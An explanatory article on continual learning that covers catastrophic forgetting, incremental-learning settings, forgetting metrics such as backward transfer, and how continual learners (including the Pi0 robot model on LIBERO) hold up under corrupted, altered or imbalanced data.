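# Robustness of continual learning to shifted, imbalanced and unfamiliar data

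## What does a standard continual-learning test measure?

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to earlier data, and expecting it to keep its earlier skills. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Ordinary training shuffles all the examples together and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's errors. In continual learning, the examples arrive in stages. For example, a model might train on pictures of cats and dogs first, then on cows and horses when most of the cat and dog pictures are no longer available.

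The main practical motive for continual learning is to reduce the cost of retraining. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that companies that receive new data tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on everything they have. Training on the new data alone is cheaper, but it severely damages the network's earlier abilities.

That damage is called catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Each training step moves the parameters towards values that suit the new task, and nothing in ordinary training keeps them near the values that suited the old one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, found that even a little training on new material caused drastic losses, although Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the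 many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. Researchers therefore measure what continual learning loses by comparing it with joint training, which uses all tasks' data at once. Fixing the parameters in place would prevent forgetting but also prevent learning, a tension known as the stability-plasticity dilemma.

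### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

The difficulty of a sequence depends heavily on what the learner must work out for itself at test time. The usual terms for this come from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), which illustrates them with Split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that arrive in five pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on.

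In task-incremental learning, the learner is told which pair a test digit comes from and chooses between its two digits. In domain-incremental learning, the learner isn't told the pair, but it answers the same question for every pair, such as whether the digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the learner must identify the digit among all ten without being told the pair. If $x$ is the input, $c$ the task (here, the pair) and $y$ the label within the task, the learner must learn the mapping $(x,c) \to y$ in the task-incremental setting, $x \to y$ in the domain-incremental setting, and $x \to (c,y)$ in the class-incremental setting.

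That last mapping is much harder than it looks, because the learner has to tell a 1 from a 2 without ever having seen the two together in training. Most of the research has also focused on it. In *CLAD*, Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022) reviewed the continual-learning papers from three large 2021 conferences and found 188 classification experiments. In 90% of them, the experimenters had split an ordinary dataset at random so that each class appeared in only one task.

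### How methods try to prevent forgetting

The most widely used remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training. In its simplest form, called experience replay, the learner keeps a small memory buffer of these examples and minimises $\ell_{\text{current}} + \ell_{\text{replay}}$, the sum of its loss (a measure of error) on the new data and its loss on the buffer.

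Regularization stores no images and restrains change instead. Elastic weight consolidation, the standard example, adds to the loss a penalty of the form

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current parameters, $\theta^*$ for their values at the end of the previous task, and $\Sigma$ for an estimate of how much each parameter mattered to the earlier tasks. Important parameters become stiff and unimportant ones stay free. A related method, learning without forgetting, penalises changes in the network's outputs rather than in its parameters.

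Parameter isolation and expansion give each task its own part of the network. Dynamically Expandable Representation adds new feature-extracting capacity for each task and leaves the old capacity unchanged, so the network grows with every task. (Its abbreviation, DER, is also used for Dark Experience Replay, an unrelated replay method.) *Semi-parametric Memory Consolidation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes of larger photographs, Dynamically Expandable Representation needed 672 MB of extra memory and ended at 63.5% accuracy, while plain replay needed 287 MB and ended at 39.6%.

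The remaining approach starts with a backbone, the layers that turn an image into a list of features, already trained on a large image collection. The experimenter freezes the backbone and trains only small additions. *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?* (2026) compares methods of this sort on a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, where the additions are prompts (extra learned inputs) or adapters (small inserted modules). A frozen backbone cannot forget, though the parts trained on top of it can. Freezing also helps a simple classifier that stores the average feature list of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average, because the stored averages stay valid. If the backbone keeps changing, the averages become outdated and the learner must recompute them from stored examples, a problem that Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) describe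 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*.

How much each remedy helps depends on the setting. In their 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues used the same dataset, Split CIFAR-100, in all three settings. The figures are final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
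| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Experience replay (100 images per class) | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

Almost every method performs well in the task-incremental column. In the class-incremental column, elastic weight consolidation scores 8.2%, barely better than the 7.7% reached with no measures against forgetting. A network that could recognise only the ten classes of the last task would score at most 10%, so both results amount to near-total loss of the other ninety classes. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that preserving the old parameters preserves the distinctions already learned but doesn't train the network to tell old classes from new ones. Replay does train this, because each batch contains images of both, but it still scores twelve points below joint training.

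### Split CIFAR-100, step by step

CIFAR-100 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes. Every class has 500 training images and 100 test images. For the comparison above, the experimenters randomly split the classes into ten tasks of ten classes each, with a different split for each of ten runs.

The learner receives the 5,000 training images of the first task and trains for 5,000 steps on batches of 256 images, or about 256 passes over the data. It then loses access to those images, except any kept in the buffer, and receives the next ten classes. The convolutional layers, pretrained on the similar but non-overlapping CIFAR-10, stay frozen throughout. Freezing them gave similar or better results for every method. A buffer of 100 images per class, as in the table, eventually holds a fifth of the whole training set, which is fairly generous.

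To track the learner's progress, an experimenter tests it after each task on all the classes it has been trained on so far. The test set grows from 1,000 images after the first task to 10,000 after the last. In the class-incremental version, the learner must pick one class for each image without being given the image's task.

Standard tests leave out, by design, much of what could trouble a deployed system. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs and are just as clean. Every class has the same number of examples. Every test image belongs to a class the learner has already trained on, so "none of these" is never the right answer. The tutorial *Continual Learning Beyond Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Scenarios* (Carta and Lomonaco, 2023) contrasts popular benchmarks, where the data changes abruptly, classes are balanced and old classes never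 return, with real streams, where change can be gradual, old classes come back and some classes are more frequent than others.

The name "Split CIFAR-100" covers several versions of the test. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that published versions use anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used twenty tasks of five classes and showed the model each image once instead of hundreds of times. Scores from versions that differ this much should not be ranked together.

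### The accuracy matrix and the scores computed from it

The results of such a test form a triangular table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the notation $R_{i,j}$ for the test accuracy on task $j$ after the learner has finished training on task $i$. The lower triangle, which covers the tasks learned so far, is enough to measure forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also fill in the rest of the square, testing the learner on tasks it has not yet reached, to measure whether earlier learning helps with future tasks.

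Take an invented learner with three tasks of equal size:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean over tasks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| After task 2 | 70 | 88 | | 79 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 75 | 87 | 74 |

Final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} R_{T,j}$ for $T$ tasks. Here it is $(60+75+87)/3 = 74$. Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the right-hand column, $(90+79+74)/3 = 81$. Researchers often label the two "Last" and "Avg", as in *Hierarchical Dual-Subspace Decoupling for Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

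Average incremental accuracy is nearly always higher than final accuracy, because it includes the early stages, when there are few classes to confuse and little to forget. On ImageNet-100, Liu and colleagues measured an average of 49.4% for plain replay but only 39.6% at the end. For a network with no protection against forgetting, the average was 26.3% and the final accuracy 9.2%.

Carta and Lomonaco point out that a class-incremental test gets harder at every stage because there are more classes to choose from, so part of such a decline is not forgetting. Joint training helps to separate the two effects, since the list of classes still grows but all the old data stays available for training. In the same ImageNet-100 experiment, joint training averaged 84.2% and finished at 82.9%, a gap of 1.3 points, compared with almost ten for replay. Most of replay's decline in this experiment must therefore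 come from learning in sequence.

Forgetting itself has several definitions. The commonest takes each earlier task and subtracts its final accuracy from its accuracy just after training. Task 1 falls from 90 to 60, a loss of 30, and task 2 from 88 to 75, a loss of 13, so average forgetting is 21.5. Task 3 has had no chance to decline and does not count. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato write the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it backward transfer:

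$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right) = -21.5.$$

A positive value would mean that later training had improved the old tasks.

A variant of backward transfer in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) measures the drop from the best earlier accuracy on a task instead of the accuracy just after training. The two measures give the same result in the example, but they would differ if accuracy on task 1 had risen from 90 to 92 after task 2 before falling to 60. The loss would then be 32 under the variant and 30 under backward transfer.

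LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated robot-manipulation tasks from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), uses something further removed, called negative backward transfer. For each task, it averages the drop over all later checkpoints, not just the last, and then averages over tasks:

$$D_j = R_{j,j} - \frac{R_{j+1,j} + \dots + R_{T,j}}{T-j}, \qquad \text{NBT} = \frac{D_1 + \dots + D_T}{T}.$$

Here $D_j$ is the mean drop on task $j$, with $D_T$ set to zero. For the robot, the entries $R_{i,j}$ are success rates instead of accuracies. In the matrix above, $D_1$ is the mean of $90-70$ and $90-60$, which is 25, and $D_2$ is 13. The last task has no later checkpoint, so $D_3 = 0$, but the sum is still divided by three, which gives $(25+13+0)/3 \approx 12.7$.

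The same learner therefore has a forgetting score of 21.5 or 12.7, depending on the formula, and a score means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it. The LIBERO figure is lower for two reasons. Including intermediate checkpoints reduces the measured loss on task 1 from 30 to 25, and dividing by $T$ instead of $T-1$ counts a task that could not have declined. Dividing by two would give 19. With ten tasks, dividing by $T$ lowers the score by only a tenth, but the effect of the intermediate checkpoints remains.

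A low forgetting score is a good result only if the model had learned something it could forget. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, with the same network (ResNet-T), a parameter-isolation method called PackNet had a negative backward transfer, which measures forgetting, of 0.08, compared with 0.32 for experience replay. But PackNet had also learned less. Its success rate, averaged over checkpoints during the learning of each task, was 0.22, compared with 0.48 for experience replay. Accuracy and forgetting therefore need to be read together, although both are averages and can hide a lot of variation.

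### What the field tests on in 2026

Researchers still use the split datasets. In an October 2026 review, Korte and colleagues chose fourteen widely used benchmarks and training protocols as a representative sample, which includes Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-100 and Permuted MNIST. In Permuted MNIST, each task scrambles the pixels of the same digits in a new way.

Their list also includes more natural image streams. CORe50 has short videos of 50 hand-held objects against changing backgrounds. CLEAR tracks how the look of everyday things changes over the years. In CLOC, the model predicts which of 712 regions a photograph was taken in, using 39 million images ordered by date. CLAD-C uses images of road users cropped from dash-camera footage of three days and nights. Its six classes are naturally uneven, with many cars and few tricycles, so Verwimp and colleagues score it by the mean of the per-class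 accuracies to keep cars from dominating. Plain sequential training scored 36.8 on that measure, and replay with a class-balanced buffer scored 53.5.

The list also includes tests of robot control (Continual World and LIBERO) and language models. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer catalogue for language models, including TRACE, a sequence of eight text tasks; TiC-LM, which trains a model on 114 successive snapshots of the web; and tests of agents that accumulate memories or skills outside their parameters.

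The rise of frozen backbones has led image-classification tests to use harder data. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) lists three widely used class-incremental benchmarks, each split into ten tasks: Split CIFAR-100, Split CUB-200 (200 species of birds) and Split ImageNet-R (about 30,000 cartoons, sketches, graffiti and other renditions of 200 classes). Some evaluations now use a wider range of datasets. *DuoCL* (November 2026) uses ten, including CORe50, CLEAR, CLOC, ImageNet-R and CIFAR-C, a version of CIFAR with common image corruptions such as noise and blur.

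### Three ways to depart from the standard test

In their 2025 memory-consolidation paper, Liu and colleagues argue that continual learners should also face inputs whose appearance has changed, classes of very unequal size, and classes they have not been taught. Each of these conditions can be defined in terms of probabilities. Let $P(x)$ describe which inputs occur, $P(y)$ how often each class occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ which label is correct for a given input. In the standard test, these three probabilities are the same in the training and test data for any one task.

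Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ differs between training and test while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, an image of a cat in fog is a shifted input, and the learner should still classify it as a cat. Concept shift is a separate problem in which the correct label changes, as when a politician moves to another office. Most continual-learning research leaves it aside.

In a long-tailed distribution, the training $P(y)$ is far from uniform, with a few common "head" classes and many rare "tail" classes. The imbalance ratio is the number of examples in the rarest class divided by the number in the most common one. If the most common class has 500 images and the rarest has 5, the ratio is 0.01, though some authors invert the fraction and report 100. When the test set is balanced, $P(y)$ differs between the training and test data, which Carta and Lomonaco call prior probability shift. The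 rare classes then count as much in the score as the common ones.

The last departure is that test inputs may belong to classes the learner has not been taught. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues, task $j$ introduces the classes $Y_j$, so after task $b$ the learner knows $\mathcal{Y}_b = Y_1 \cup \dots \cup Y_b$. An unknown-class input is a test input whose true label lies outside $\mathcal{Y}_b$, and the learner should reject or flag it. An ordinary classifier cannot, because it must choose one of the classes it knows, which will always be wrong. The set of known classes grows with each task, so a picture of a horse is an unknown-class input only until the task that introduces horses.

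All three definitions compare training data with test data. Continual learning, by definition, also involves change between tasks: each new task brings a different $P(x)$ and, in the class-incremental setting, a different $P(y)$. Hou and colleagues distinguish this shift between tasks from the gap between training and test data within a task. Success with one does not imply success with the other. For example, a driving system may learn to drive on clear days, then at night, then in rain, and pass a test on all three, yet fail in snow, which no task contained.

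The same distinction applies to ImageNet-R. *SPARCL* (2026) describes it as a domain-shift benchmark, and its cartoons and sketches do differ from the ordinary photographs used to pretrain the backbone. But experimenters normally split ImageNet-R into training and test sets, so the learner trains on images of this kind before it is tested. The shift is between pretraining and the benchmark. A high score shows that the learner adapted to unusual images after seeing examples of them, not that it can cope with a shift it never trained on.

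Training can also be imbalanced in a standard test, even when the benchmark has the same number of images per class. In the last task of Split CIFAR-100, a learner with 100 stored images per class trains on 500 images of each new class and 100 of each old one, an imbalance ratio of 0.2. In a long-tailed test, some classes also have few images to begin with, before the buffer discards any.

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for both shifted inputs and inputs from unknown classes, although the two require opposite responses. Gupta and colleagues use "out-of-distribution detection" to mean noticing inputs from classes the model has not learned. In the catalogue of Hou and colleagues, the agent benchmark SEAGym has out-of-distribution tests that measure transfer, so the system is supposed to solve them. For example, a classifier trained on cats and horses should still label a cat in fog as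 a cat, but it should flag a giraffe as unfamiliar instead of labeling it a horse.

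## Does a learner that remembers its tasks stay robust when inputs change?

Final accuracy and forgetting scores come from test images that resemble the training images. A learner can do well on both and still fail to recognise a cat in fog. To check, an experimenter takes the model saved after each task, called a checkpoint, and tests it again on altered copies of the same test data. The alterations appear only in testing, and the model's parameters stay fixed throughout. (Altered training data, and models that keep adapting during use, raise different problems and have sections of their own.)

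### Corruption tests

Most tests of this kind use synthetic image damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the standard with ImageNet-C, a test for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. It applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each, producing 75 damaged versions of the test images. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. They imitate everyday image defects rather than deliberate attacks, and a network must not train on any of them. CIFAR-100-C is the equivalent test for the CIFAR-100 images.

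*PASS++* (2024) applied the test to class-incremental learners, which were trained on clean CIFAR-100 images in ten phases and then tested on the 15 corruptions at the mildest severity. The paper concludes that even at this severity, existing incremental learners are "highly unreliable" for safety-critical use.

Two papers from 2026 use CIFAR-100-C to argue that a new training method makes continual learners more robust. Tran, Vargas and Than (2026), in *LCA*, start from a pretrained vision transformer. They train a small set of extra parameters on each task and merge these sets into one, keeping the largest change to each parameter. Merging alters the features the network produces, but the classifiers for earlier tasks stay the same and no longer match those features.

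Local Classifier Alignment is their repair. The learner stores each class as a Gaussian distribution in feature space, that is, as a mean and a covariance. After merging, it draws artificial feature vectors from these distributions and retrains all the classifiers on them. The loss for class $i$ is

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\ell(z)-\ell(z')|\,\big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are random draws from the Gaussian of class $i$ and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises a classifier whose loss varies a lot within one class, and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 in most experiments. Tran and colleagues prove an upper bound on the test error that contains a similar term, so a steadier loss tightens the bound. But the bound assumes that test features follow the stored Gaussians, and fog or blur may push an image's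 features well outside them. Whether the method helps with corrupted images is therefore a matter for experiment.

Their corruption score, $\text{Acc}_C$, is the mean accuracy over all 95 combinations of 19 corruption types (four more than in ImageNet-C) and five severities. Their overall robustness score, $\tfrac12(\text{Acc}_C+\text{Acc}_P)$, averages this with $\text{Acc}_P$, the accuracy on CIFAR-100-P, which applies small changes such as shifts and rotations. Adding the alignment step raised accuracy by just over 2 points on CIFAR-100-C and by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-P, and it helped with every type of alteration.

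The other method, SACK, changes the order in which a learner sees new classes (Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale, 2026, *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning*). It first identifies which visual concepts, such as "round ears", the network's last layer already responds to, then compares them with a language model's descriptions of the new classes. Early in each task, the learner trains more often on new classes that resemble what it knows, then gradually shifts to training on all new classes equally often.

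Kundargi and colleagues tested iCaRL, an established replay method, with and without SACK on three corruptions: contrast, frost and JPEG compression. At severities 1 and 3, iCaRL was often 3 to 5% more accurate with SACK after most tasks. At severity 5, SACK made almost no difference.

### Accuracy under corruption and accuracy kept

A higher score on corrupted images doesn't always mean greater robustness. Take two invented learners:

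| | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 80 | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Learner B | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |

Learner A scores higher on corrupted images, so it is the better choice of the two for use in fog. But its lead shrank from 20 points on clear images to 8 on corrupted ones. Corruption hurt it more, and it scores better in fog only because it started with a higher score in clear weather. The share of its clear-weather score that a learner keeps is more informative about whether a training method reduces sensitivity to corruption.

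The share of its accuracy that a model keeps under corruption can also mislead. A classifier that guesses at random among 100 classes scores 1% with or without corruption, so it keeps 100% of its accuracy. A fair report therefore gives both accuracies along with any ratio between them.

The designers of the corruption tests knew of the problem. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, defines a relative corruption error. For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$,

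$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)},$$

where $E$ is an error rate and AlexNet is an older network that serves as the yardstick. The numerator is the extra error that corruption causes, so a network gains no credit for being accurate on clean images. On this measure, robustness appeared to decline from AlexNet to the later and more accurate ResNet. In the 2019 version, Hendrycks and Dietterich call the change negligible. Either way, ResNet's progress on clean images had not made it less sensitive to corruption.

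Neither Tran and colleagues nor Kundargi and colleagues report a relative measure, but both give clean accuracies that allow a rough check. Local Classifier Alignment raised average incremental accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 by 2.0 points, from 92.8% to 94.8%. The gain on corrupted images was about the same, so the method seems to have made the learner better in general without making it much less sensitive to corruption.

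The evidence that SACK improves robustness is stronger. SACK raised iCaRL's final accuracy on clean images by 1.15 points, from 49.35% to 50.50%, and the typical gain under mild and moderate corruption was larger. However, these gains are not directly comparable, because the clean figure is from the end of training and the corrupted figures cover most stages of it. The test also covers only one learner and three corruptions. Kundargi and colleagues count SACK's gains on ImageNet-R as further evidence of robustness to shift, but there the learner trains on the unusual renditions before the test.

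None of these comparisons shows whether a continual learner loses robustness as it learns. A low score on corrupted images at the end of training could mean that the learner was once robust and forgot, or that it was never robust. To tell which, researchers would need to test robustness on each task just after the learner learns it, and again after every later task.

### Near-zero forgetting on ordinary scenes, heavy forgetting on altered ones

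In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. These models had seemed to handle continual learning well. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large pretrained ones forget very little, and suggested relying on strong pretraining and a small amount of replay instead of more complex algorithms.

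Ruiz and colleagues first reproduced that result with a model called Pi0. It combines a network pretrained on images and text with an "action expert", which starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a short series of movements. The model learned each of the four LIBERO suites separately, with the ten tasks in each suite in a fixed order. In the Spatial suite, the robot always moves a black bowl to a plate, but the bowl starts in different places. In the Object suite, it puts different groceries in a basket. In the Goal suite, the setting stays the same but the required action changes. LIBERO-10, the hardest suite, has longer and more varied tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a coffee pot on it.

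Ruiz and colleagues trained the model for 10,000 steps on each task. For replay, they stored 1,000 camera frames from each earlier task and drew half of every training batch from this store. After each task, they tested the new checkpoint on all the tasks learned so far, using 50 fixed starting positions per task.

They then repeated the tests on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the same tasks in seven ways: camera angle, lighting, background textures, object layout, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, and sensor noise. The robot should still complete the same task, so these are shifted inputs, although some of the changes go beyond appearance. The model never trained on any of them, and its replay store held only ordinary scenes.

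The table gives the average success rate on each task just after the model learned it, followed by negative backward transfer, LIBERO's measure of forgetting. The figures for altered scenes are averages over the seven alterations. All values are fractions, so a forgetting score of 0.40 means the success rate dropped by an average of 40 percentage points.

| Suite | Success when learned, ordinary scenes | Success when learned, altered scenes | Forgetting, ordinary scenes | Forgetting, altered scenes |
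|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | 0.64 | -0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | -0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | -0.036 | 0.16 |

On ordinary scenes, the model forgot almost nothing, and its performance improved slightly on three of the four suites. On altered scenes, success often fell to about zero after just one or two more tasks, a drop that testing only on ordinary scenes would not reveal.

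LIBERO-10 was not necessarily the least affected by altered scenes, even though its forgetting score is by far the lowest. Its tasks began at an average success rate of only 0.18, so that rate could not fall far. The formula also counts the last of the ten tasks as zero. If the other nine had dropped to complete failure, the score would have been about $0.9 \times 0.18 \approx 0.16$, which matches the reported figure.

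Assuming the last task began near its suite's average, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.42 for Goal, 0.47 for Spatial and 0.58 for Object. The learner therefore lost nearly all its success on altered scenes in Goal and LIBERO-10, and roughly 85% in Spatial and Object. This matches the detailed results, where nearly every later test of an earlier Goal or LIBERO-10 task ended in failure.

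The first two columns also show that altered scenes were harder even before any forgetting could occur. Changing the lighting usually did the least damage, and changing the robot's starting position usually did the most. In the Object suite, success just after learning was 0.87 with altered lighting and 0.21 with an altered starting position. Rewording the instruction was especially harmful in the Goal suite, where success fell from 0.72 to 0.25. Every task in that suite has the same setting, so the robot depends on the instruction to know what to do.

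### What changed inside the model

In the Spatial and Object suites, the model still had some success on a few earlier tasks in altered scenes at certain checkpoints. These exceptions tended to occur at the same tasks and checkpoints whichever alteration the test used. Ruiz and colleagues correlated the later success rates between each pair of alterations. The average correlation was 0.73 for Spatial and 0.82 for Object, and no pair fell below 0.53. If the model had simply lost its ability to handle, say, new camera angles, the camera results should have followed a different pattern from the rest. Ruiz and colleagues take the shared pattern as a sign of a common cause in the model's internal features.

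A simpler explanation could be that easy tasks stay easy when scenes are altered. Accounting for success on ordinary scenes lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.72 and 0.81. But success on ordinary scenes was high nearly everywhere, so it is a weak measure of which tasks are easy. Some tasks may tolerate any kind of alteration for reasons that don't show up in ordinary scenes.

To look for the cause, Ruiz and colleagues examined the model's features at three points: after the vision encoder, which processes the camera images; after the multimodal part, which combines images with the instruction; and in the action expert. They compared the features from two checkpoints with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold the features that two checkpoints produce for the same frames, with each column centred on zero, then

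$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the frames have the same geometric arrangement in both sets of features, and lower values mean more drift. Two checkpoints normally steer the robot differently and so receive different inputs. To compare them fairly, Ruiz and colleagues fed both the same recorded movements and images.

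On ordinary scenes, features drifted little between the time a task was learned and the end of training. On altered scenes, the vision encoder drifted by almost the same amount, with a difference of at most 0.02. The multimodal part drifted slightly but consistently more on altered scenes, and the action expert showed the largest difference, though this varied much more between tasks. This suggests that the model still encodes altered scenes much as before, and that the problem arises later, when it combines visual features with the instruction and selects a movement.

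The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the recordings came from different checkpoints. Recordings of ordinary scenes came from the final checkpoint, while those of altered scenes, where the final checkpoint mostly failed, came from the checkpoint that had just learned the task. Ruiz and colleagues point out that a mismatch between recordings should also have affected the vision encoder, which showed almost no difference.

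The study's last analysis used linear probes, which are linear formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's features. The probes predicted the positions of the robot's gripper and the object it was handling. Their score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Probes fitted on ordinary scenes did well on ordinary scenes but failed badly on altered ones, where the median $R^2$ for the object's position was about -1.3 from multimodal features and -3.3 from action features. New probes fitted on altered scenes recovered much of the performance.

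Information about positions therefore seems to survive when scenes are altered, but in a form that a reader trained on ordinary scenes can't use. Ruiz and colleagues call this misalignment. If they are right, the network still has the useful knowledge and might be repaired without relearning it.

Misalignment explains the forgetting itself less well. For the gripper's position, the transferred probe was the worst of the three in 96.6% of all combinations of checkpoint and task. A share that high must include many checkpoints that had only just learned the task, when the robot still succeeded in about half of the altered scenes in three of the suites. A mismatch already present then can't by itself explain why the robot later failed. The mismatch would have to grow during training, and comparing probe scores just after learning with those at the end would test that directly. Ruiz and colleagues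 also describe their feature analysis as correlational, and all their results come from one model and one random seed.

### Is the cause learning in sequence, or fine-tuning?

Pi0 learned tasks in sequence and was fine-tuned (trained further after pretraining) for 100,000 steps on a narrow set of ordinary scenes. Either could have damaged its robustness. Ruiz and colleagues don't include the natural control, joint fine-tuning, in which the model trains on all ten tasks at once for the same number of steps. If that model's success on altered scenes also fell to zero, the sequence would not be the cause.

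Even late in training, the model could still learn a new task in a moderately robust way. In the Object suite, the ten tasks averaged 0.64 on altered scenes just after the model learned each one. If the last five had started near zero, the average could not have exceeded about 0.5. Long fine-tuning therefore had not made the whole model fragile. The loss affected the earlier tasks, which the model now practised only through replay.

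That fits the usual account of forgetting, in which new tasks overwrite old skills and replay restores only what the stored frames cover. It also fits a second account, in which the model memorises those few frames. Each batch had eight samples, four of them from replay, so the model drew about 40,000 replay samples during each new task. While it learned the second task, all of these came from 1,000 frames of the first, so it saw each frame about 40 times on average. That much repetition could narrow a skill even without competition from other tasks. Joint training on the full demonstrations would remove both problems, so experimenters would also need to vary the size of the replay store to separate them.

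In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) do include a joint-training control, but they measure a different kind of generalisation. They trained similar robot models on a sequence of tasks with reinforcement learning, giving a reward only when the robot succeeded at a task. They used no replay or other protection against forgetting. After the full sequence, they tested each model on tasks it had never trained on. The table shows their results for LIBERO's Spatial suite, in percentage points.

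| Training | Final success on learned tasks | Forgetting | Success on held-out tasks | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, in sequence | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 | +5.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, joint | 85.8 | n/a | 51.2 | -0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, in sequence | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 | -50.4 |

With reinforcement learning, training on tasks in sequence did not reduce performance on held-out tasks, and even gave better results than joint training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies recorded demonstrations, almost completely eliminated performance on held-out tasks. Learning in sequence therefore doesn't have to damage a model's broader abilities, and the training method can matter far more than the order of the tasks.

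Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the actions each method trains on. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every demonstrated action, even those the model was very unlikely to take, and this can require large changes to the model. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts. It can only raise or lower the frequency of actions the model already takes, so the model moves away from its starting point gradually.

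In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the training method worked only when combined with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and a large pretrained model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction $BA$, the product of two much narrower matrices, so the adapted matrix is $W = W_0 + BA$. When they trained all the weights instead, or used a small pretrained model, success on held-out tasks fell to zero.

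The results of this experiment and the one by Ruiz and colleagues are compatible. Ruiz and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with replay, trained the whole vision encoder, and tested learned tasks in altered scenes, whereas Hu and colleagues tested new tasks in ordinary scenes. Hu and colleagues also ran sequences in which each task had its own camera position, lighting or robot location, and forgetting stayed below 2 points. But the model trained under each of those conditions, so this result shows that it can cope with changes from task to task, not how it would handle a change that appears only in testing.

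### How fine-tuning can destroy pretrained robustness

In image classification, a single round of fine-tuning can cause a large loss of robustness, with no task sequence at all. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, measured this with a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight variants of ImageNet, among them sketches, cartoons, corrupted images and photographs of objects from unusual angles. The experimenter fine-tunes a pretrained model on one variant and tests it on the other seven, before and after. If $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on variant $j$ before fine-tuning and $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy after fine-tuning on variant $i$, the change in robustness is

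$$RI_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of variants. The overall score is the mean of $RI_i$ over all choices of $i$. Because the benchmark compares each model with its own earlier performance, a model gets no credit for starting out strong.

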